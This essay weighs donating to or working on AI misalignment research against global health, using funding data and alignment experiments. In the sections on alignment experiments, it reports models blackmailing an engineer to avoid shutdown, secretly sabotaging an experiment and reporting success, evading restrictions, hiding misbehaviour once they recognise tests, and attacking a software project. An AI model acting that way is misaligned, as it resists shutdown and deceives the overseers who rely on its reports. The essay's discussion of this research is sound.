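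Multiplying the average risk from misalignment by the average share of it that research would remove could easily overstate the value of research, because research may help least when the risk is highest. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a research programme would remove half of it. If it is hard, the risk is 18% and the programme would remove a hundredth of it. The average risk is 10% and the average share removed is about a quarter, so multiplying the averages gives a cut of about 2.6 percentage points. Calculating the cut in each case and then averaging gives about 0.6 points. A person who takes her estimate of the danger from pessimists and her estimate of what research can do from optimists will make this mistake, which favours alignment research.

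Moorhouse also warns about problems that yield most of their value only once they are fully solved, which may include parts of alignment. People rarely know the difficulty of such a problem precisely enough to show that the world will fall just short of solving it and that a little more effort would probably succeed, though they sometimes argue this. In Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, doubling the effort has a 15% chance of success if the difficulty could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range, and 5% if the range is a millionfold. Cotton-Barratt replied that relying on a single best guess can also make people too pessimistic, because someone who thinks a problem is far too hard will overlook the chance that it is easier. He added that extra work often brings a solution forward rather than determining whether it is ever found. This is less reassuring for alignment, because a solution found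 after the catastrophe would be no use.

### How 80,000 Hours came to rank AI first

80,000 Hours has been looking for the most pressing problem for more than 15 years, and its answer has changed several times. *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, by its co-founder Benjamin Todd, describes these changes.

In 2009 the founders were thinking about global health. The poorest 800 million people live on about $1,000 a year, and the US poverty line is $15,650. Yet all countries together give less than $200 billion a year in development aid, while the United States alone spends $1.7 trillion on welfare. Poverty abroad was worse than poverty in the US, affected more people and got less money, and cheap treatments already existed.

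Factory farming came next, and 80,000 Hours thinks it causes suffering on an even larger scale. Philanthropists spend about $400 million a year trying to end it, less than 1% of what donors give to international development. There was also evidence that the problem was tractable. One campaign spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and by 80,000 Hours' figures it has spared about a billion birds, at less than ten cents each.

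The founders then began to count future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. If humanity lasted another 100 million years, with one generation per century, there would be a million more generations. On this view, the most important problems were those that could end civilisation. Climate change ranked lower than many people would expect, because 80,000 Hours found nothing in the UN climate panel's scenarios to suggest that warming would destroy civilisation, and the world already puts about $1.6 trillion a year into climate projects. Preventing the worst pandemics probably gets less than $10 billion, although there are practical things to do, such as testing waste water for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment.

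It turned to AI in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. It reasoned that creating computers smarter than people would be one of the biggest events in history and would bring new risks to human survival that few people were working on. Its case relied more on importance and neglectedness than on any proven way of making progress.

This history shows that a ranking can depend heavily on moral judgements. Factory farming rose in the ranking because the founders decided to count animals, and pandemics and AI rose partly because they decided to count people who don't yet exist. A donor who counts only people alive today could apply the same formula to the same spending figures and rank the problems differently. She might still put AI first, but she would have to believe that catastrophe is more likely or have more faith in the research.

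How much weight to give different kinds of good is also a judgement. On 80,000 Hours' published scale for comparing problems, cutting the risk of extinction by 1% is as important as ending extreme poverty. 80,000 Hours says that such trade-offs are extremely uncertain and that it does not fully explain its reasons for them.

80,000 Hours is appropriately modest about the results. Each two points on its scale represent a factor of ten, and it treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. Its scores could therefore imply that one problem is 30 times better to work on than another, and it still wouldn't be confident that the first deserved priority. The fivefold advantage of problem B in the table would be almost no reason to prioritize it. 80,000 Hours also doesn't believe that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, as some of its scores imply, partly because a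 very high score may just be a mistake.

### Objections to the framework

The framework is easy to misuse if its terms are used loosely. Someone might call a problem tractable because another $1 million would achieve a lot. But if that is only because others spend so little, multiplying by neglectedness counts the low spending twice. 80,000 Hours addressed this in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) by replacing a qualitative score for tractability with the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Doubling costs more in a crowded field, so this definition leaves the size of the budget to be counted under neglectedness.

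People can also draw the boundaries of a problem to suit themselves. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is one of the most promising parts of it. Using one boundary for importance and another for spending is worse. An advocate for AI safety might count every death that AI could cause, including deaths from engineered pathogens, but count only alignment researchers' salaries as spending, ignoring everything governments spend on biosecurity.

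Even with consistent boundaries, much of the work on a problem may come from people with other aims. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, for example, but ordinary biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness, and gives such problems a lower score for tractability because others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. This method works if people remember to lower the tractability score. The adjustment matters for misalignment because AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products do what customers ask.

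A well-funded problem can still have neglected solutions. Global health gets about $300 billion a year, so a donor who looked only at that total might never consider bed nets. But in one dataset, the best health treatments were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Errors had exaggerated the very top result, but the best treatments were still far ahead after corrections. Other solutions, such as mass childhood vaccination, are extremely effective but already have the support of governments and large foundations. The donor should therefore compare the best available malaria charity with the best available misalignment project, because comparing whole fields would miss what makes GiveWell's recommended charities unusual.

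Some problems don't have diminishing returns. Clearing a heap of rubbish costs about the same per tonne from start to finish, so how much others have spent hardly affects what an extra dollar achieves until the heap is gone. Other problems have increasing returns at first. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of finding and distributing a COVID vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for delivering vaccines to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Early work can still be valuable if it attracts later funding. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are rare across whole fields, except perhaps when fewer than about 100 people work on a problem. Where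 they occur, a small donor should find out whether others will fund the rest before she gives.

The most serious doubt about neglectedness is that people may have good reasons for neglecting a problem. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight with little justification. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because "we do not have an attack". More ordinary obstacles can also leave a problem neglected. One commenter on Kwa's post had looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat and could not find any organisation to fund.

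80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people ignore a problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about those it affects. If you care about future generations ten times as much as most people do, you should expect to find opportunities to help them that are about ten times better by your standards, because nobody else has taken them. This argument works well for problems whose victims have no money or votes. It is less convincing for misalignment if the catastrophe could come soon, because it would then kill people who have both, including the people building the AI. Their neglect of the problem would need another explanation, such as disbelief or competition between companies.

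Kwa's argument limits how much a sceptic can rely on the claim that a problem is hopeless. If one problem is 300 times as important as another and equally neglected, Kwa thinks it is usually implausible that lower tractability would make their priority about equal. In his typical case, doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of solving the problem. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%, and he thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be completely solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the typical one in either direction, a hundredfold range in all.

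A commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. Kwa answered that he was assuming that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness, which implies the conclusion. That is fair, but it means the hundredfold limit is only as reliable as the assumption of logarithmic returns. Kwa also makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and for problems that nobody knows how to attack.

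Alignment might be one of those exceptions. Another commenter estimated that researchers had already spent about 100,000 hours on it without agreeing on a solution, and argued that this was evidence of its difficulty. Commenters then discussed a school student who has worked on a maths problem for 100 hours and failed. One view was that she probably still has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, since she might find a trick. Another was that she may have tried every method she knows, so more time would be wasted. A third commenter mentioned that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. If that is right, alignment research could be far more than a hundred times less tractable than work on malaria, and neither the size of the danger nor the shortage of researchers would be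 enough to make it the top priority.

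## How neglected misalignment is in 2026

Step 4 of the counterargument is still right that few people work on misalignment. But the field has far more money than it had two years ago, and many popular claims about how neglected it is rely on figures from 2024 or earlier.

### What AI safety gets

According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the $336 million total that Loi and colleagues cited in objecting that worries about AGI receive outsized resources.

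These are commitments, and some of the money will take years to spend. Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep misaligned AI under control, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. By its estimates, they gave about $570 million in total in 2025 and will give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The largest after Coefficient Giving are the OpenAI Foundation, with $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $200 million.

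The 2026 total is probably too high. Manifund warns that it counts some money twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by 1 November, and its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. But the total leaves out government money and Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety research in Britain. It seems safe to say that philanthropists will commit between $1 billion and $2 billion to AI safety in 2026, and that only part of this will go to work on misalignment.

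80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment and control. Control research looks for safeguards that would work even if an AI system were misaligned. The figure is based on a 2025 estimate of about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, so the number doing technical research is probably nearer 600. A similar count in 2022 came to about 400 people in all, so the workforce nearly tripled in three years.

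### What the other problems get

The table's figures for other problems are mostly older. Except for health aid, they come from 80,000 Hours, which relies largely on data from about 2024.

| Problem | Coverage | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Philanthropy, 2026 | $1 billion to $2 billion |
| Factory farming | Philanthropy | About $400 million |
| Worst-case pandemics | All funders, relevant work only | $1 billion to $10 billion |
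| Climate change | Philanthropy | $6 billion to $10 billion |
| Climate change | All finance, public and private | About $1.6 trillion |
| Health in poorer countries | Aid, 2025 | $39.1 billion |
| Development in general | Aid | Under $200 billion |

AI safety is still neglected compared with climate change, but the size of the gap depends on which funding one counts. Total climate finance is roughly a thousand times as large as AI safety funding, though it includes a great deal of commercial investment. Climate philanthropy is only a few times as large. An 80,000 Hours chart that counts only government and grant money shows about $100 billion for climate change and $1 billion for alignment and control. 80,000 Hours meant the $1 billion as a generous upper estimate, but Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more than that to AI safety.

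AI safety is now less neglected than factory farming, whereas in 2024 it was more neglected. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety that year were less than half of what all philanthropists spent on ending factory farming. In 2026 they are about two and a half times as much.

Work on the worst pandemics has also grown. 80,000 Hours thought that the efforts most likely to help in such a pandemic received less than $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving has since raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026, which is still a small fraction of what it gives to AI safety.

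80,000 Hours also says that risks from AI receive under 1% as much investment as global health. This is still true if global health means the $300 billion a year that 80,000 Hours uses elsewhere, but no longer true if it means only aid, since even $1 billion for AI risks is about 2.6% of the $39.1 billion in global health aid.

### The fall in health aid

While funding for AI safety grew, aid for health shrank. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, puts health aid at $39.1 billion in 2025 and expects it to fall to $36.2 billion by 2030 (Devpolicy, *New and important research findings about global health financing*, 2025). The 2025 figure was 21% lower than in 2024, mainly because the United States cut its funding by 67%, or more than $9 billion (Think Global Health, 2025). Other governments have made cuts too. In *An Emergency in Global Health*, the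 philosopher Peter Singer notes that Britain reduced its health aid by 39%, and cites a projection that cuts to maternal and child health aid could contribute to 4.5 million extra deaths of young children by 2030.

OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) puts health aid in 2026 at 63% below its 2022 peak, back to a level last seen in 2008. It projects further decline because large donors have planned cuts until at least 2028. The peak is a misleading baseline because it included emergency spending on COVID-19, but the end of that spending doesn't explain the fall since 2024.

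Private donors have replaced very little of the lost health aid. GiveWell approved $418 million of grants in 2025, of which about $53 million went to urgent needs that the American cuts had created. Total health aid fell by about $10 billion that year, roughly 200 times that amount. Some of the programmes that lost money were probably not very cost-effective, so not every lost dollar was necessarily as valuable as a dollar spent on bed nets. But cuts this large and sudden probably left some new funding opportunities as good as the old ones.

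### Safety work inside AI companies

The estimate of 1,000 people is least reliable for AI companies. It includes only about 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, 15 of them at OpenAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, she counted roughly 373 people focused on making AI safe, including about 200 at OpenAI, among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

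The counts of 15 and 200 must use different definitions of safety work, because six months of hiring can't explain the difference. Neither definition is obviously right. Someone who stops a chatbot from helping to make a bioweapon works on safety but not on misalignment. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions may reduce everyday misalignment without having "safety" in her job title. *How much of AI labs research is safety* counted publications instead, but its author doubts that publications are a good guide to what companies are doing.

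A donor estimating how neglected misalignment is should count company researchers who are solving problems she would otherwise pay someone to solve, and mostly leave out those who work only on faults that would embarrass the company next year. Counting the first group makes misalignment less neglected than it appears from philanthropic spending alone. Company researchers probably do some of both kinds of work, but outsiders don't have the data to say how much of each.

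Many people prefer to compare safety work with spending on AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours says 1,000 researchers is a tiny number next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in more powerful AI. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, about seven times what all 13 funders on Manifund's list will give in 2026.

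But this gap does not measure neglectedness as the formula defines it, just as oil companies' spending on drilling does not measure how neglected climate change is. Capabilities spending matters because it may bring dangerous systems closer and make research on today's models obsolete sooner. Those effects belong under importance and tractability, so including them under neglectedness as well counts them twice.

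### Whether money or people are scarce

Coefficient Giving says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own work. It encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power. Both may be worth paying for, but they raise spending per researcher, so six times the money will not buy six times as many researchers.

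Plenty of people evidently want to work on AI safety, but the field is probably short of people with enough experience to lead the work and of grantmakers with time to assess unknown applicants. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative that Manifund hosts, distributed $1 million among 33 projects. It had received 581 applications, and reviewers had endorsed 91 of them, so most of the endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Although the field as a whole is much richer than it was, a donor who personally knows a good applicant may still find an excellent use for $3,000.

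A graduate choosing a career should look mainly at how many people already work on misalignment. More money generally makes an extra researcher more useful, because she can get the computing power and colleagues she needs. If funding has grown faster than the workforce, as it seems to have, the case for donating to AI safety has weakened more than the case for working in it. That second case assumes she is the kind of researcher the field is short of, and repeated rejections from fellowships are some evidence that she isn't.

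### What a sixfold increase does to the next dollar

If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the resources a field already has. If the whole field grew as fast as Coefficient Giving's commitments, which rose about sixfold from $168 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2026, an extra dollar would now achieve about a sixth of what it did in 2024, other things equal. Coefficient Giving is only one funder, but judging by Manifund's figures, funding from the others seems to have grown even faster between 2025 and 2026.

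The answer also depends on what counts as resources. Research findings accumulate, so one could count everything funders have ever committed instead of one year's money. If Coefficient Giving had committed $600 million by the end of 2024 (an invented figure), its total would reach $1.95 billion by the end of 2026, and an extra dollar would achieve about 31% of what it did before. Alternatively, one could add company spending to the annual figures. If companies spent $500 million on relevant research in both years (also invented), the annual total would have risen from $668 million to $1.5 billion, and an extra dollar would achieve about 45% of what it did before. Counting company research makes misalignment look less neglected but the recent change look smaller. The square-root returns that Cotton-Barratt expects in young fields give 41% with the original figures.

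Importance and tractability may also have changed. In the formula, a sixfold fall in neglectedness leaves marginal value unchanged if importance multiplied by tractability has risen sixfold. For a donor who put the risk of catastrophe at 3% in 2024 and puts it at 18% now, the rise in importance is enough to offset the fall. A donor who already put it at 20% would also have to believe that research has become more productive, since six times 20% is 120%.

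The number of good projects may have grown since 2024. Researchers can now study real incidents, such as the attack during AISI's test, where they once had to imagine them, and Coefficient Giving says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about. But marginal value depends on the last project to get funded, which can be worse than it used to be even when there are many more good projects. Coefficient Giving is also spending faster partly to get organisations ready for future donors, so its growth doesn't show that an extra dollar of research is as useful today as it was in 2024. It says it will go on rejecting many good proposals, though, which suggests that it has not yet run out of things worth funding.

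Health aid, by contrast, has fallen 21%, which raises the value of the next dollar of aid by about 27% if returns are logarithmic. Together, the two changes have reduced the value of a dollar for AI safety by a factor of about 7.5 relative to a dollar for global health. A donor who thought in 2024 that AI safety was 100 times as good a use of money as global health would now think it about 13 times as good, while one who thought it was five times as good would now put global health first.

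### Money from AI company shares

Much more money may be on its way. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Giving away 10% of that each year would add $37 billion to annual giving in the United States. The 10% is an assumption, and most of the assets are shares whose price changes daily.

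Anthropic went public at $83 a share in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Four days after the first day of trading, the price was $87.64 and the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The next morning the price was below $83, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), which would put their value below $136 billion. That fall of more than $20 billion in five days is over ten times what all the funders on Manifund's list will give in 2026.

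These figures exclude the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. A month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the public offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company says in its filing that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The company has not said when its charitable fund will start to pay out.

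Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety either. Pollard reports that charities working on global health, poverty and animal welfare are preparing for a share of it. Anthropic's first corporate gifts include money for Bay Area food banks and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. But even 5% of $37 billion a year would be $1.85 billion, enough to roughly double the AI safety field.

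TNW points out that the budget for checking AI companies now depends on their value and would shrink if their shares crashed. It adds that the case for checking them would grow stronger then. That second claim is doubtful, because a crash would probably also leave the companies with less money to build more powerful systems, which might give researchers more time.

How neglected misalignment is for a donor today depends partly on how much of the planned money will arrive soon enough to matter. If transformative AI is twenty years away, later gifts could far exceed anything people give in 2026, and she should already treat misalignment as well funded. If it is three years away, much of the money may arrive too late, particularly because organisations need time to hire and plan. And if her $3,000 pays for a project that an Anthropic employee would have funded in 2028, she has brought the project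 forward by about two years, which is worth a lot only if people need the results during those years.

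## Whether more work on misalignment reduces the risk

Even if misalignment is neglected, spending more on it could be a bad use of money if nobody knows how to make progress. Step 4 of the counterargument assumes that more work would reduce the risk. The evidence for that is much less direct than the evidence that the best health programmes work.

### What a health trial can measure

Researchers in the MORDOR trial randomly assigned communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to receive either azithromycin, a common antibiotic, or a placebo for their young children twice a year. Azithromycin cut child deaths from all causes by 14%, according to *Spillover of Azithromycin Mass Drug Administration and Child Survival*. In Niger, 27.5 of every 1,000 children in the placebo group died each year. About five fewer per 1,000 died in the azithromycin group (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 6.6, from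 *Optimizing the Number of Child Deaths Averted with Mass Azithromycin Distribution*), so treating 200 children for a year saved about one life.

Later trials can correct the conclusions of earlier ones. The World Health Organization at first recommended azithromycin only for infants, partly because wider use might breed resistant bacteria. *Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality* (O'Brien, Arzika et al., 2024) then compared treating all children under five with treating only infants. The results supported treating the whole group, according to CIDRAP's *Trial supports mass azithromycin distribution to all kids under 5*. Researchers also found that resistance became more common in a bacterium that causes pneumonia.

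Donors still have to make some inferences. Coefficient Giving has funded a $6.3 million programme to give azithromycin to infants in Burkina Faso, although an earlier trial there and in Mali found no added benefit when children also received drugs to prevent malaria. Donors must judge which trial better predicts the effect of the new programme, but both trials at least measured deaths.

Nobody can run a controlled trial of whether extra funding for alignment research prevents catastrophes, because there is only one world and nothing to compare it with. Instead, researchers test methods on current models and have to infer whether the same methods would prevent a disaster involving much more capable ones.

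### Experiments in which alignment training worked

Some of the most encouraging experiments come from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests that gave them a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They first tried the obvious method, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

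When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training. Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples much less like the tests, in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice. These worked equally well with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

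In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found something similar at OpenAI. They trained a model as usual but mixed in a small amount of material on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests for deception and cheating, than one trained with the same computing power but without that material. When they used only conversations about health, the model still improved on tests unrelated to health. It was also harder to corrupt afterwards with bad medical advice, but this comparison is weaker because the model it was compared with had received no reinforcement learning (training by reward). They call their results an "early proof of concept".

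So alignment researchers have methods to try, unlike people who want to build antigravity. But most of these researchers work for AI companies and can train the companies' own models, which outsiders usually can't do, so their success is weak evidence about what one more researcher at a non-profit would achieve.

### Where the training has fallen short

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

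This contradicts Kutasov and colleagues less than it seems to. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in unfamiliar situations Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. Only some training carries over to new situations, and researchers mostly have to find out which by trying it. The result can also depend on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

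The better methods have limits too. Anthropic had applied them to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, presumably including Mythos 5, which later attacked a real software project in AISI's test. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also call aligning superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

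Researchers who look for new failures keep finding them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave each of 12 models a role in a fictional AI experiment that it had already objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing data the experiment needed with zeros and reporting success. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so once. The other ten models never interfered secretly across 200 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly.

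Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so these rates don't show how models behave in ordinary use. Opus 4.5 never acted covertly, which is mildly encouraging because they had developed the scenario partly by trying it on that model.

Despite all this, we still have to guess about later models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but still worries a great deal about future ones.

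### Whether progress is keeping pace

Each new generation of models can fail in ways that the last one didn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unaided for very long periods. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed the problem. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access.

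Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Problems may also be getting harder to spot, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

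Capabilities therefore seem to be moving faster than alignment, but alignment work could still be reducing the risk. The risk could rise every year and still rise less than it would have without the work, just as malaria deaths can rise in a year when bed nets save many children. The marginal value of the work depends on how much higher the risk would otherwise have been, and nobody can observe that.

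### Weak feedback

Alignment tests can also stop working without anyone noticing at first. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misalignment dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. Mortality trials don't have this problem, because knowing that she is in a trial doesn't protect a child from malaria.

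Researchers can sometimes check whether their tests for misalignment work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not mistake either of two harmless models for a saboteur. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and a dangerous model might hide it well.

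Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Misalignment could still be tractable, because tractability depends on how much the work would reduce the risk, whether or not anyone can measure the reduction. For example, a diplomat who talks two governments out of a nuclear war may do more good than any charity, even though no trial could show it.

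Poor measurement does slow progress, though. Suppose a funder has $19 million to spend on ten lines of research that each cost $1 million a year, and only one of them works. If she can't tell which, she might fund all ten for 1.9 years and get only 1.9 years of useful research. If she could find out after the first year, she would spend the remaining $9 million on the one that works and get ten years of useful research in total.

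Alignment researchers do get some feedback of this kind. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers used to focus on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) recounts that they moved on after trying to apply the technique to various problems. Nanda and colleagues say the team now tries to solve problems directly and to measure its progress as it goes.

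Because of the sceptical prior, a donor should also be less confident in a rough guess about alignment research than in a well-tested estimate for azithromycin. Among Coefficient Giving's leaders, Alexander Berger gives GiveWell's health grants a little extra credit for being safer and better supported by evidence, whereas Otis Reid thinks Coefficient's cost-effectiveness comparison already takes this into account. Reid's approach avoids double counting, as long as the comparison does account for both.

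### Work that someone would have done anyway

Even if alignment research works, a donor achieves little by funding work that a company would soon have done anyway. Companies will fix some kinds of misalignment for commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, repaired its long-running model without a donor's prompting. One of its remedies was to train the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which also made it a better product. Companies have weaker reasons to study failures that may not appear until models are far more capable, or to publish findings that could delay a release.

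AI might work on reducing misalignment too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) told AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

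This suggests that misalignment is more tractable, but it may leave less for a graduate who was planning to spend forty years on that kind of work. However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. On other problems, such as getting a model to reveal everything it knows, people can't easily check the answer, so mistakes by an AI doing the research could go unnoticed. If AI takes over the measurable part of the field, extra money should go to the problems whose answers are hardest to check.

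Early work on misalignment can have lasting influence, which is one reason not to wait until AI can do all of it. Anthropic already uses Claude models to help develop their successors, so a fault in today's model, or a repair to it, could affect later ones. Methods that work also spread quickly within a company, as Anthropic's adoption of Kutasov and colleagues' methods shows. But early work can also matter less than people hoped, and DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders is an example. The argument for starting early is strongest for work that will take years whoever does it, such as training people to judge whether an AI's research is sound.

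### Whether the field can use more money

A post on the blog The Counterfactual argues that safety research can't absorb billions of dollars. It estimates that the field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers, and reports that three people on Coefficient Giving's technical team gave out $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each.

The field may be short of grantmakers rather than good projects. The post quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who says his team tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants, while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, the field could use much more money once it has more people to give it away. But he is judging his own team's grants, and weak feedback in this field makes such judgements hard to check.

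Global health can expand more easily. In seven months Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because delivery of health programmes is easier to scale up than research or advocacy. Even so, it expects the extra money to do less good per dollar. It will fund work that buys a year of healthy life for $100, whereas its previous limit was about $50.

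The Counterfactual argues for spending much of the AI money on politics and the media instead. It says that without legislation, every technical advance in safety is "effectively optional". That goes slightly too far, since OpenAI paused its own model without a law requiring it to, but a company losing to a rival might not. The post says the AI industry spent $105 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, while one safety group, the CAIS Action Fund, spent $310,000. This comparison exaggerates the gap because other groups also lobby for safety, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one of them.

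Policy work can also reduce the risk, so a donor who doubts that researchers will solve alignment might still support it. A law could make companies test their models more thoroughly or delay a dangerous release, neither of which needs a scientific breakthrough. Policy doesn't replace research, though, because a law couldn't make companies use an alignment method that nobody has invented.

Spending money on politics is also easier than achieving something with it. The post takes the cost of films and election campaigns, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, as a sign that they could absorb the money. But *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, earned only $713,480 in American cinemas despite excellent reviews. The post attributes this to poor distribution, which may be right. Still, even a popular film might not change a law, and it would be hard to tell whether it had.

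### Safety work that makes things worse

Some safety work may have sped up AI. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. It made models better behaved, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew more money into building powerful AI. In 2017 Coefficient Giving gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. OpenAI would probably have found the money elsewhere, but its models are now among those that worry safety researchers most.

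The usual reply is that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers can add very little to that work, while these researchers make up a large part of the effort on safety. This is convincing for most projects, especially those that only test models for dangerous behaviour. It is less convincing for a new training method, because a single good idea can matter far more than you would expect from its budget, as human feedback did.

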